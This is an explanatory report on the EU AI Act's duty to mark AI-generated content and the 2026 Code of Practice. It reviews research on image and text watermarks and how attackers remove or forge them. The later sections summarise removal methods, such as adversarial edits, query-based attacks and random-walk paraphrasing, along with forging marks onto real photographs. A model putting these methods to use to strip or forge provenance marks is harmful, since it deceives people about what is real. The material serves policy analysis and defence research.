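# Is robust watermarking technically feasible? The dispute over the EU Code of Practice on AI-generated content

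## What the AI Act and the Code ask for

Article 50(2) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) requires companies that offer generative AI systems in the EU to mark the images, audio, video and text those systems produce, so that software can recognise them as artificial. Opinions differ on whether anyone can do this well. A mark helps little if people can strip it from a fake photograph or copy it onto a real one, but the Act requires robust marks only "as far as this is technically feasible". In June 2026, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turned the duty into measures that companies can sign up to voluntarily. WITNESS (2026), a human-rights organisation, had asked for stronger rules on privacy, on the record of a file's history, on public reporting and on open-weight models, which anyone can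 download and run. Others complained that watermarks make AI writing worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that experts reject that claim, when the AI developer Anthropic set out how it would mark the text of its model Claude.

### Marks and detection errors

Suppose an image generator produces a realistic photograph of a flooded railway station. The file can carry signed metadata, which consists of a note recording the picture's AI origin and a cryptographic signature that reveals any tampering with the note. The main open standard for such notes is C2PA. If someone takes a screenshot of the picture and posts that instead, the new file doesn't include the note. The legal publisher Mondaq points out that content can lose its metadata whenever people copy, reformat or re-upload it.

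An image watermark is a signal in the pixels, too faint for people to see, that a screenshot copies along with the image. It is robust if a detector can still read it after the screenshot has been cropped and compressed once or twice. In fingerprinting, the company stores a compact description of each image it generates, without changing the image, and later compares pictures found online with these descriptions. Logging, which is simpler and suits text better than images, means keeping the output word for word.

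A detector may miss the reposted flood picture even though the company marked it, or it may flag a press photographer's picture of a real flood. Its true-positive rate is the share of marked items it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of unmarked items it wrongly flags. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a platform that checks a million genuine photographs would label 10,000 of them as artificial. Detectors typically compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so whoever sets the threshold trades one error for the other. A true-positive rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate. Attackers can cause either error, by removing the mark from marked content or forging one on unmarked content.

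### Article 50(2), phrase by phrase

The duty falls on providers, the companies or bodies that develop generative AI systems and place them on the EU market. The first sentence of Article 50(2) requires them to mark their systems' outputs in a form that machines can read, and to make those outputs "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The second lists four qualities that their technical solutions must have "as far as this is technically feasible": they must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The type of content, the cost of implementation and the generally acknowledged state of the art all affect what counts as feasible.

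The fullest official interpretation is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), adopted on 20 July. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission reads the first sentence as imposing two linked duties, to mark and to provide a means of detection, and a provider must fulfil both to comply.

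Effectiveness means that the solution lets people tell the provider's artificial content from other content. Reliability is accuracy under normal conditions. Robustness is accuracy after the content has been changed, which for the Commission includes deliberate attacks as well as ordinary editing. Interoperability means that detection works across systems, whichever technique a provider chose.

"Technically feasible" covers what a provider can implement with currently available technology, methods and engineering practice. The European Commission treats this as an objective matter, so a start-up is not excused because it lacks engineers. Cost is a separate consideration, and it matters when a technique's expense is out of proportion to what it adds. The "state of the art" is what the field accepts as good practice, and need not include experimental research. Providers therefore do not yet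 have to adopt a stronger watermark that has just appeared in a conference paper, but they must adapt as the technology matures.

The duty does not cover source code, including natural-language comments that form part of it. The law firm William Fry cautions that separate documentation or explanatory text from the same system would still count as ordinary text. Short outputs such as single words, image captions and interface labels are also outside the duty. Translations are exempt because the Commission lists them among its examples of standard editing and minor alteration, which Article 50(2) exempts. Summaries are not exempt, nor are rewrites that change style, structure and meaning.

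The Commission left out source code and labels because the rule is meant to protect people from deception, which is not a risk when a compiler processes code. The exclusions also remove some technically difficult cases. In December 2025 the Code's drafters had listed software code and very short texts as open problems, and worried that marking short texts would badly damage their quality or usefulness.

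### Two readings of the feasibility clause

The phrase "as far as this is technically feasible" has two possible readings. It could mean that every provider must mark its output, but an authority may expect only as much robustness as is feasible. Or it could exempt a provider from marking where no good mark exists. If a company's text watermark disappears when someone paraphrases the text, the company must still apply it under the first reading but may leave it out under the second.

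The grammar favours reading the clause as a limit. The clause qualifies the four adjectives in the second sentence, and the first sentence has no such qualification. A defender of the release reading can answer that a duty to make content detectable is pointless where nothing can detect it, and that legislators do not usually demand the impossible.

Recital 133, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, makes that answer harder to defend. It calls it appropriate to require providers to embed solutions for both marking and detection, and lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods, logging and fingerprints as examples, alone or combined. A provider whose watermark fails would have to explain why none of the others is feasible. Recital 135 refers to the obligation on detection, and the European Commission cites both recitals when it insists that a mark without a detector is not enough.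 Even under the limit reading, then, a token mark that no tool can find satisfies neither sentence.

The Guidelines mostly treat the feasibility clause as limiting the duty to mark content, not removing it. Solutions must meet all four requirements "insofar as this is technically feasible". A provider need not use a technique that is undeveloped, unavailable on the market or unfeasible to implement, but the duty remains. The Commission makes an exception for real-time content in a video game or virtual reality, which may go unmarked when marking is not technically feasible, provided that people consume it immediately, nobody records or spreads it, and they know that it is artificial. This exception would be hard to explain if infeasibility could never lift the duty, and its extra conditions would serve no purpose if infeasibility always did. The clause therefore probably limits the duty in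 general and lifts it only in narrow cases.

The Code contains its own release, but the cutoff fits the Guidelines poorly. Signatories (the companies that have signed the Code) need not watermark text shorter than 200 tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. Raw text cannot carry metadata either, so a chatbot's hundred-word answer needs no mark at all under the Code. Yet such an answer is nothing like the captions and labels that the Commission excludes. Either the drafters applied the release reading here, or the Commission's category extends well beyond its examples, and neither document settles which. For longer text, by contrast, signatories must apply the watermark "even though it may have lower reliability".

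### At least two layers

Bontcheva and colleagues start from the premise that in most cases "no single marking technique suffices to meet the four requirements". Signatories must therefore apply at least two layers of marking to images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF or Word document. These are digitally signed metadata, with a time stamp where the system has access to the time, and an imperceptible watermark that is difficult to separate from the content. The Code does not name a metadata standard, but according to IPTC, the standards body of the news media, only C2PA fits the description.

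The layers make up for each other's weaknesses. Anyone with software for the open standard can check signed metadata, and the signature reveals tampering, but the metadata is easy to remove. A watermark is part of the pixels, but reading it generally takes a detector built for that technique. In the flooded station example, the original file has both marks and the screenshot has only the watermark. Once a repost strips the metadata, detection depends on how well the watermark survives.

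Two kinds of output need only one layer. Metadata is enough for an AI system built into a physical product, in a closed and mainly instructive environment such as a car's navigation system, provided that technical measures stop the output from leaving the product. For free-form text, such as replies in a chat window, only the watermark is mandatory.

Fingerprinting and logging are optional, and a signatory cannot rely on them alone. The two-layer rule applies only "so long as" no single technique can meet all four requirements, and a signatory may switch to one technique after proving that it performs at least as well. The European Commission also accepts one technique or several, provided that the whole solution meets the legal standard. Its draft Guidelines of May 2026 had been firmer. According to the law firm Covington's summary of the draft, no single technique currently met all four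 requirements, and a combination was necessary.

### The four tests

Signatories must meet the tests "holistically across all marking techniques", so no individual layer has to pass on its own.

The test of effectiveness is whether people can access the detection result and understand it. It has no quantitative metric. The Code calls for an assessment with users, and signatories may run panel studies.

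To assess reliability, signatories measure error rates on unaltered content. They must show low rates on samples of their own marked output and on other content, which may include the output of other companies' AI. They must also report how accuracy varies with the content's length, size, diversity and meaning.

Robustness has two parts. The first concerns ordinary handling, for which Bontcheva and colleagues give three groups of operations:

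- changes that leave the parts of the content in place, such as added noise, compression, screenshots or, in text, swapped words and look-alike letters from another alphabet;
- changes that shift the parts, such as cropping, mirroring, rotation, time stretching, paraphrase, and translation into another language and back;
- a passage through the physical world, such as printing and scanning a picture, or filming a screen.

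The second part concerns malicious attempts to copy, remove or modify a mark, or to regenerate the content to get rid of it. Signatories choose which attacks to test based on what is plausible for the type of content and where it will circulate. They assess whether the solution can verify a mark's integrity, that is, whether someone has tampered with it to misrepresent the content's origin. This test suits forgery better than removal, because complete removal leaves no mark to verify. Removal shows up only in the error rates, which signatories must measure again after each kind of alteration or attack. The glossary describes an error rate as the probability of misclassifying content as AI-generated. That covers false alarms but not the misses that successful removal causes. However, the requirement to test on marked samples suggests that the drafters meant to count both.

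For interoperability, signatories must use established open standards for metadata from the start. Watermark detectors, for which no such standards existed in June 2026, must reach a minimum level of interoperability by February 2027.

None of the four tests sets a numerical pass mark. Signatories must reach a "high level" of reliability and "low" error rates, but there is no maximum false-positive rate, no minimum true-positive rate, and no stated strength of compression that a watermark must survive. A company that detects 99 percent of its images at a false-positive rate of 1 percent and one that detects 70 percent at 0.01 percent could both claim to comply. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test against internal benchmarks and industry best practice, subject to review by the authorities. Because the scoring is holistic, the design of those benchmarks matters a good deal.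 Metadata left in the test images can raise the result, so the tester has to strip it, as happened with the screenshot, to measure the watermark itself.

### From the first draft to the final text

The drafting took about nine months, with three rounds of consultation. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025) set out broad and mostly mandatory measures. *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, March 2026) made several of them voluntary, and the final text followed on 10 June.

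| | First draft | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | "multiple layers", number left open | at least two | at least two, with one enough for free-form text and closed products |
| Fingerprinting or logging | mandatory "where necessary" | optional | optional, and insufficient alone |
| Marking at model level | mandatory for signatories that supply models | encouraged | encouraged |
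| Role of the watermark | "withstands typical processing steps" | "robust backup" for metadata | "robust mechanism to complement" metadata |
| Required robustness | "high level" | "high level", as far as feasible | "intended performance levels", as far as feasible |
| Named metric for attacks | none | attack success rate | same metrics as for reliability |

The change on model-level marking has the widest practical reach, because many companies build products on a model that another company trained. If the model marks its own output, every product built on it inherits the mark. Under the first draft, signatories that released open-weight models also had to train a watermark into the weights. The drafters admitted that the security of such a watermark is "inherently limited", because the key is distributed with the model, at least implicitly. In March they explained that they had made voluntary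 the elements that went beyond the Act's obligations. This explanation is plausible for model-level marking, since Article 50(2) binds providers of systems and does not mention models. Agence Europe reported the change under the headline *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*. WITNESS asked for open-weight requirements a few weeks later, but the final text does not contain them.

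The first draft of the Code, in December, required signatories to keep fingerprints or logs to fill any gaps left by their metadata and watermarks. The second draft, in March, made this optional, citing privacy, security, scale and cost. The first draft also required signatories to offer a signed certificate of origin as another backup for text. The second only encouraged this, and the final measures omit it.

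The final Code covers more kinds of damage to a watermark than the drafts did, but it is vaguer about how well the mark must survive them. The December draft defined a watermark as hard to remove without affecting the fidelity of the content. The final text defines it as one that a detector can recover after alteration, which addresses a determined attacker less directly. The second draft, by Bontcheva and colleagues, committed signatories to strive for the "highest possible" level of each quality and barred them from using operational constraints to circumvent the marking and detection measures. The final text refers instead to the "best possible balance" between the qualities and drops that bar. It also drops a requirement to measure how reliability varies with entropy, meaning how much real choice a model has about its next token. But the list of ordinary operations grew after March to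 include printing and scanning, filming a screen and translation cycles, all of which are hard for a watermark to survive. The law firm Freshfields finds that the final Code "tempers down" some of the first draft's obligations, which is fair for the duties on fingerprinting and models but describes only part of the change on robustness.

### Legal status and timetable

The Code is voluntary and adds no obligations to those in the Act, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* web page, and the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, will review it at least every two years. On 8 July 2026 the Commission found the Code adequate for demonstrating compliance, and the European AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed that finding the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).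 Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, but the authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the Code's measures. Providers who don't sign must show compliance by other means, and the Commission expects them to compare their measures with the Code's, for instance in a gap analysis. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

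Article 50(2) has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market from that date. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), a Polish news report from that day, lists the technical marking of text, images, audio and video among the duties taking effect. Providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply. Content generated before 2 August does not need to be marked retroactively.

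## Whether marks in images, audio and video can be removed or forged

When someone posts a screenshot of the flooded station picture, only the watermark is left to show that the picture is artificial. The watermark has to survive ordinary handling, such as compression and cropping. It may also have to survive deliberate attempts to remove it, and it should be hard to forge. A watermark can survive almost all ordinary handling and still be easy to remove or forge.

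### How a picture carries a watermark

Google's paper *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's watermarking system has marked more than ten billion images and video frames. After an image model generates a picture, a neural network called the encoder changes the pixel values very slightly. Another network, the decoder, computes the score that decides whether a picture counts as marked.

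Engineers train the two networks together. The encoder marks a batch of pictures, the training program randomly alters marked and unmarked pictures (by blurring or rotating them, for example), and the decoder classifies each one as marked or unmarked. The program adjusts both networks to minimize the average error, while keeping the visible difference between each original and its marked version below a limit. A higher limit makes the mark sturdier but easier to see. The mark can also carry a message, such as an identifier for the model that made the picture, though a longer message is harder to recover from a damaged copy.

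Google tested SynthID-O, the version of its watermark that it offers to partner companies, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of alteration, including compression, noise, rotation and overlaid text. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the decoder detected 99.98 percent of the marked pictures when the strength of the alterations varied at random, and 99.72 percent at the harshest settings. The runner-up among seven competing models detected 90.62 and 83.37 percent under the same two conditions. Google chose the alterations and ran the test, and a different set might have favored a competitor. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that everyday editing defeats image watermarks in general.

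A watermark's robustness to random alterations is much weaker evidence that it will withstand an attacker. Training reduces the average error over random alterations, but an attacker needs only one alteration that works and can search for it. Gowal and colleagues write that training against the worst case "remains largely unsolved" and that "perfect security is impossible". They say they aim to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they can.

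### The impossibility argument

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) goes further and argues that a capable attacker can defeat any watermark. It defines a watermark as strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the output, and as weak if it resists only a specified set of changes. The paper's theorem rules out strong watermarks, even when the attacker knows neither the secret key nor which scheme the company uses.

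The theorem assumes that the attacker can judge quality, meaning how well a picture answers the prompt. The attacker must also be able to make small random changes that preserve quality at least sometimes. A low success rate is enough, because the attacker can discard the failures and try again. A long series of these changes must be able to turn any good picture into any other, and must "mix", meaning that after enough steps the result no longer depends on the starting picture.

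Under these conditions, the attacker takes a random walk among good pictures. After enough steps, the current picture is in effect a random draw whose probability does not depend on the key. A detector with a low false-positive rate must classify nearly all such pictures as unmarked, so the attack succeeds with a probability close to 1 − *e*, where *e* is the false-positive rate. If the walk mixes only among pictures of at least median quality, the guaranteed probability falls to about half of that. The number of attempts needed increases with the mixing time and decreases as a larger share of the changes preserve quality.

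Critics have questioned each assumption. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking a piece of work is usually no harder than producing it, so the watermarked model could itself act as the quality judge. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested this on text. Its best automated judge scored only 77 percent against human ratings on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, and the judge's errors add up over a long series of edits. Image quality is also hard to judge automatically, since Gowal and colleagues found little correlation between the usual computed measures and human ratings. But this objection weakens as models improve. The judges in the text experiment belonged to the GPT-4o generation, far behind current models, and Zhang and colleagues had predicted that better models would favour the attacker.

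The assumption about small changes fails when a prompt has only one good answer, but then there is no room for a watermark either, so the objection does little to help the defender. A request for a photograph of a flooded station, by contrast, has an enormous number of good answers.

Mixing is the most doubtful assumption. Harel-Canada and colleagues ran walks of up to 1,000 steps and then asked a language model which of two starting texts each result came from. It answered correctly in 98.8 percent of 4,555 tests, and stronger models resolved the rest, so the results still carried traces of their starting texts. Mixing may also fail because small edits may not lead from one good output to another without producing bad ones in between. The steps between two finished stories may include nonsense, and a picture halfway between two photographs may be a blur.

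However, slow mixing weakens the guarantee that the attack will succeed more than it weakens the attack itself, because an attacker only has to get outside the small set of marked outputs. None of the text walks had mixed, yet they removed the watermark 26 percent of the time, or about 10 percent after human reviewers threw out the degraded results.

There is little direct evidence for images. Zhang and colleagues attacked two older watermarks, using up to 200 pictures for each. Before the attack, the probability that an unmarked picture would show as strong a watermark signal was below 0.00002. After the attack, this probability averaged 0.06 for one watermark and 0.21 for the other, and GPT-4 rated the attacked pictures only slightly below the originals. The researchers call these results preliminary because the model that made the changes was not much weaker than the model under attack.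 Someone who already has an equally good unmarked model can generate a new picture instead of removing a watermark.

### How much alteration any keyed mark can survive

A later result needs no assumptions about judges or mixing. In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) treat a watermark as a string of symbols that only the holder of a secret key can recognise. If the symbols are bits, an attacker can change half of them before recognition has to fail. For an alphabet of *q* symbols, the limit is 1 − 1/*q* of the string, or three quarters when there are four symbols.

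In the proof, an attacker replaces every bit with the result of a coin toss. This changes only about half the bits, since the rest keep their old values by chance, but the new string is random and unrelated to the key. A detector that rarely raises false alarms must therefore classify it as unmarked, while a detector that tolerates changes to slightly more than half the bits must classify it as marked. No detector can do both, however much computing power it has. Francati and colleagues also construct codes that tolerate changes to any share of the bits below half, so the threshold is exact.

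The theorem counts symbols of the code, which are usually not pixels. Scrambling half the symbols might ruin the picture, which would gain the attacker nothing. Francati and colleagues tested whether a harmless edit could scramble that many. They used a watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song for diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. The scheme hides its bits in the initial noise, and the detector works backwards from the finished picture to estimate them. It gets about 10 percent of them wrong even in an unedited picture. Compression heavy enough to cause obvious damage raised the error rate to 32 percent, and the detector still found the mark. But one routine change to the framing, barely visible to a viewer, raised the error rate to about 50 percent, and detection failed in all of the more than 1,000 trials.

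Francati and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary edits already reach the limit in practice is true of the scheme they tested, but not of image watermarks generally. In Google's test, SynthID-O detected the watermark in 99.97 percent of pictures after the harshest geometric alterations.

### Removal in experiments

How much an attacker has to damage the picture depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) compared two neural watermarks, VideoSeal and TrustMark, with Broken-Arrows, a 2008 scheme that uses no neural network. They marked 200 photographs with each scheme at equal strength and set the detectors to raise one false alarm per million images. They measured changes to the pictures by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). A higher ratio means a smaller change, and each increase of 10 dB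 means the average squared difference between pixels is ten times smaller. Adding the watermark alone gave a ratio of 42 dB.

| What the attacker has | What Gesny and Giboulot found |
|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the detector | VideoSeal fails after a change of about 60 dB, close to rounding error; removing Broken-Arrows every time takes about 40 dB, even when the attacker has its key |
| Yes-or-no answers from the detector | Removing Broken-Arrows every time takes a change nearly 15 dB larger than for the neural schemes |
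| A stand-in that imitates the detector or judges quality | Broken-Arrows is the most secure against small changes (35 dB or above); VideoSeal does better if the attacker accepts more damage |
| No access and no feedback | All three schemes hold until the change reaches 30 dB or worse, with VideoSeal marginally ahead |

An attacker with full knowledge can thus erase VideoSeal's mark with a far smaller change than the one that added it. Gesny and Giboulot explain that a neural detector, because it learns from a finite set of pictures, has blind spots where a tiny but well-chosen change reverses its decision. Broken-Arrows instead converts the picture into a list of numbers and measures the angle between that list and a secret direction. This method has no blind spots, so the attacker has to move the picture away from the secret direction.

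The comparison left out cropping and rotation, which modern schemes typically handle, and the long messages they were designed to carry, so it doesn't establish that the older scheme is better overall. But it does show that a neural watermark's good score on ordinary edits is a poor guide to its security.

*MarkNull* (2026) reports removing the mark of a deployed system, SynthID-Image, from all 20 images in a test, at an average of about 25 dB. With so few images, the true success rate could easily be below 90 percent. A change of 25 dB is fairly large by Gesny and Giboulot's measure, although viewers may not notice it.

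Goonatilake and Ateniese argue in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) that a picture may not pass as ordinary even after its watermark is removed. They ran six removal methods and trained a separate detector to recognise the traces of each. At a false-positive rate of about 1 percent, every detector recognised at least 99 percent of the processed pictures. Of 750 pictures from five of the methods, only one lost its watermark, stayed close to the original and escaped the trace detector.

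This helps defenders, but only to a limited extent. Each detector was trained on examples of the removal method it was looking for, so it might miss a new method that leaves different traces. Goonatilake and Ateniese also prove, under idealised assumptions, that a watermark can be removed without a trace. Even when a detector finds a trace, it is weak evidence that AI made the picture, because someone could run the same removal process on a real photograph.

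Most of this work concerns still images. Gowal and colleagues describe the literature on video and audio watermarks as sparse, and suggest this may be because the methods usually carry over from images. They expect their conclusions about threats and deployment to hold for audio. The impossibility argument also applies to any medium in which an attacker can judge quality and make small changes. But the success rates above come from images and text, and may not hold for audio or video. A video has many frames, for example, so a detector may have more chances to find the mark.

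### Forgery and public detectors

Forgery can harm people who have never used an AI system. Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a real flood, and an official embarrassed by it has someone add an AI company's watermark to a copy. The official can then cite the detector's result to claim that the flood was fabricated. A low false-positive rate doesn't prevent this, because it measures accidental errors on unmarked pictures, and here the detector has correctly detected a mark.

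Google's encoder is designed to prevent this by making each mark depend on the picture it belongs to, so a mark lifted from one picture should not work on another. Gowal and colleagues also suggest checking a picture against stored fingerprints. The photographer's picture would then count as Google's output only if it carried the right message and matched something Google had generated. However, storage costs and false matches grow with the database, so the company eventually has to delete old entries. Repairs are also difficult because, although Google can update its decoder at any time, it can't re-mark the pictures already in circulation.

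If anyone could run the detector, the photographer could check the result without trusting the company. Signed metadata already allows this. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching one, so anyone can verify signatures but only the signer can create them. However, the signature covers the exact file, and changing a single bit breaks it. The detector for a robust watermark has to accept many altered versions of a picture, which gives a forger more ways to succeed. Publishing the detector also lets attackers study it for as long as they like.

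*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mark can in theory be robust, unforgeable and readable by anyone. In its design, a neural network computes a compact description of the picture. The company signs this description and hides both the description and the signature in the pixels. Anyone can then verify the signature and check that the description still fits the picture. The design protects against forgery and accidental damage, but an attacker can still destroy the mark.

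The weak point is the description, which must stay nearly the same when someone compresses the picture, yet nobody should be able to make a different picture match it. Otherwise a forger could reuse a genuine signature on a picture that the company never signed. Fairoze and colleagues tested how well leading image models could tell pairs of altered copies from pairs of unrelated pictures. One of the best models scored 0.986, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. After an attacker changed each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255, its score fell to 0.057, which means that it nearly always rated unrelated pictures as more alike than copies. The attacks broke every model in the test, although the better models took somewhat longer to break. Space is a smaller obstacle. A signature of standard strength needs at least 384 bits and SynthID-O carries only 136, but the picture could carry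 a reference to a database instead.

Companies have good reason to keep their watermark detectors private for now. Gesny and Giboulot consider it trivial to remove or copy a neural watermark once its detector is public. The Code requires that people have access to detection results, which a company can provide through an online service that returns only an answer. The experiment with yes-or-no replies showed that even those answers help an attacker, so the service also has to limit how many queries each user can make.

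### Models that anyone can download

Someone who runs an image model on their own computer can avoid the watermark much more easily. Systems such as SynthID-Image add it in a separate step after generation, which that user can skip. Gesny and Giboulot conclude that such marks cannot work reliably for open-weight models, whereas a company that keeps its model on its own servers can apply them to every output. Developers can instead train the mark into the weights, but whoever holds the weights can alter them.

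The other protections also fail. The user's computer adds no signed metadata unless the user wants it to, and it sends no fingerprint to the developer. There are no traces of removal to find, because the picture never had a mark. Even a binding rule on model-level marking would not affect the unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

### What marks can do despite attackers

Defenders of watermarking reply that most people who share an AI picture have no reason to hide where it came from, and that a mark that survives reposting lets platforms label those pictures. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks can be useful, for instance by making misinformation more expensive to produce or helping developers keep AI output out of their training data. Goonatilake and Ateniese likewise see a role for such watermarks in screening content and stopping less capable attackers.

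This is a good argument for labelling AI content in bulk, but a weaker one for labelling the deceptions that worry legislators most, because people who plan to deceive have the strongest motive to remove the mark. Someone who fakes the flooded station to cause panic is more likely to try to remove it than someone who makes a birthday card.

Defenders also point out that an attacker has to get past several layers. Layering works against a screenshot but helps less when a model redraws the picture, because redrawing can remove the watermark and produces a new file without the old metadata. A stored fingerprint is more likely to work, since a redrawn picture that still looks like the original may match it, but the Code leaves fingerprinting optional.

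## Why text is harder to watermark

Suppose a chatbot writes a false news report about the flooded station, and someone copies it from the chat window into a post. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the watermark is its only mark. Text also has much less room for a watermark than an image does. An encoder can slightly change millions of pixel values without anyone noticing, but a short report has only a few hundred words, and replacing one may change the meaning.

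### How a key settles the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and separate software, the sampler, draws one at random according to those probabilities. The word "water" is nearly certain after "the platform lay under a metre of", but after "hundreds of commuters were", the model might give "stranded", "stuck" and "trapped" about equal probability, and any of them would read naturally. A text watermark replaces the random numbers used in the draw with numbers computed from a secret key and the last few tokens. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the company can compute them again later and check whether the words in a text match them.

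Scott Aaronson proposed the idea in 2022 while working at OpenAI. *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on the research blog Blopig, explains the mathematics. The key gives each candidate token a number *u* between 0 and 1, and the sampler picks the token with the largest value of *u*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the token's probability. If the numbers were truly random, this rule would choose each token with probability *p*. The detector recomputes *u* for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − *u*). Unmarked text of *n* tokens scores *n* on average, and marked text scores higher because the sampler tends to pick tokens with large *u*.

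SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, uses a knockout tournament instead:

1. The sampler combines the key with the last few tokens, usually four, and uses the result to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 in each of *m* layers. Each score is in effect a coin toss.
2. It draws 2^*m* candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token appears many times.
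3. The candidates meet in pairs, and the one with the higher first-layer score wins, with ties settled at random. The winners meet again on their second-layer scores, and so on for *m* rounds.
4. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

The tournament leaves a stronger mark where the model has more choice. In a single round between two candidates, if both are the same token, the winner's score is a coin toss and averages 1/2. If they differ, the winner scores 1 unless both candidates scored 0, so its average is 3/4. If *C* is the probability that two draws produce the same token, the winner's average score is 1/2 + (1 − *C*)/4. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) uses this formula to study how edits weaken the mark. With two equally likely words, *C* is 1/2 and the average is 0.625. When only one word is possible, *C* is 1 and the tournament leaves no mark.

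### How much text a detector needs

Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* illustrates detection with a passage containing eight interchangeable words. Seven match the key, when chance alone would produce about four. But about one in 28 unmarked passages would also match seven or more times, so a detector needs many more than eight choices to rule out luck.

In a simplified version of the SynthID-Text test, the detector recomputes the *m* scores for each of the *n* tokens and averages them all. For unmarked text, this average has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/√(4*mn*). The detector then calculates *z*, the number of standard deviations by which the text's average exceeds 1/2. A threshold of 2.3 gives about one false alarm per hundred unmarked texts, and a threshold of 3.1 about one per thousand.

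The figures below are illustrative. They assume 30 layers and a watermark that shifts the average by 0.02 in ordinary prose and by 0.005 in a factual passage where the model has little choice of words.

| Text | Tokens | Expected *z* | Share detected at a 1 percent false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 200 | 3.1 | 78 percent |
| Ordinary prose | 50 | 1.5 | 22 percent |
| Factual passage | 200 | 0.8 | 6 percent |
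| Factual passage | about 3,200 | 3.1 | 78 percent |

Because *z* grows with the square root of the length, a quarter of the shift requires sixteen times as much text.

Measured results are roughly similar. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) reports that SynthID-Text detected 85 percent of 400-token answers from a small Google model at a 1 percent false-positive rate, compared with 73 percent for the best earlier scheme. The table's assumptions would imply about 98 percent at that length, so they are somewhat generous for that model.

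The simplified test treats all layers alike, but *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) points out that later layers carry less evidence because the surviving candidates are less varied. Omidi and colleagues prove that with a plain average, adding layers improves detection only up to a point, after which the true-positive rate falls towards the false-positive rate. A Bayesian score, which compares how likely each result is in marked and unmarked text, avoids this decline but takes more computation.

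The formula also assumes that the coin tosses are independent. But tables, citation lists and standard phrases repeat the same few tokens, which repeats the same tosses and can make false alarms more common than the formula predicts. SynthID-Text deals with this by ignoring repeats. Blopig would still like to see the false-positive rate that Anthropic measures on real scientific writing.

### The 200-token threshold

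The Code exempts texts shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) from watermarking because they contain too few choices to test. At that length, a detector must either miss most marked texts or flag many unmarked ones. Detection improves gradually with length, though, and also depends on the kind of text. In the table, 50 tokens of ordinary prose give stronger evidence than 200 tokens of factual text. A threshold that counts only tokens therefore requires marks on many passages where a detector will rarely find them. Delbianco and colleagues warn regulators that requiring marks on such texts does not guarantee detection.

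Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, the *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". This leaves no choice of words that could carry the watermark. Computer code often has to be exact too, so the mark appears mainly where wording can vary, as in comments. The duty excludes source code but covers the names, dates and figures in a news report, which are nearly as hard to mark.

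A similar problem arises when someone asks a model to correct the grammar in their essay. The model reproduces nearly all of the person's words, so a watermark can affect only the few corrections. A weak signal is welcome in this case because the person wrote the essay.

### Editing, paraphrase and translation

In SynthID-Text, a token's scores depend on that token and the four before it, so replacing one token can spoil the scores at five positions. If someone replaces a random share *d* of the tokens, only (1 − *d*)^5 of the positions keep their signal, or 59 percent when *d* is 10 percent. Because the detector cannot distinguish the surviving positions, it averages over all of them, which reduces the expected *z* of the 200-token prose passage from 3.1 to 1.8. Restoring *z* to 3.1 would take nearly three times as much text.

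Delbianco and colleagues simulated a detector that could report a mark as supported, not supported or inconclusive. They allowed it to wrongly find a mark in 1 percent of unmarked texts and wrongly rule one out in 10 percent of marked texts. When a tenth of the tokens were replaced, it confirmed the mark in 24 percent of marked texts that were 200 tokens long and 90 percent of those that were 3,200 tokens long. The result was inconclusive for about two thirds of the 200-token texts. The simulated watermark had a single layer, so these percentages don't apply to a commercial system.

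In the same experiment, the researchers calibrated the detector on unedited text and then tested it on marked texts with 15 percent of the tokens replaced. The detector wrongly ruled out the mark in 80 to 99.8 percent of these texts, depending on the conditions. A company that tests only unedited output could therefore publish a low error rate even if its detector is wrong about most of the edited text that people submit.

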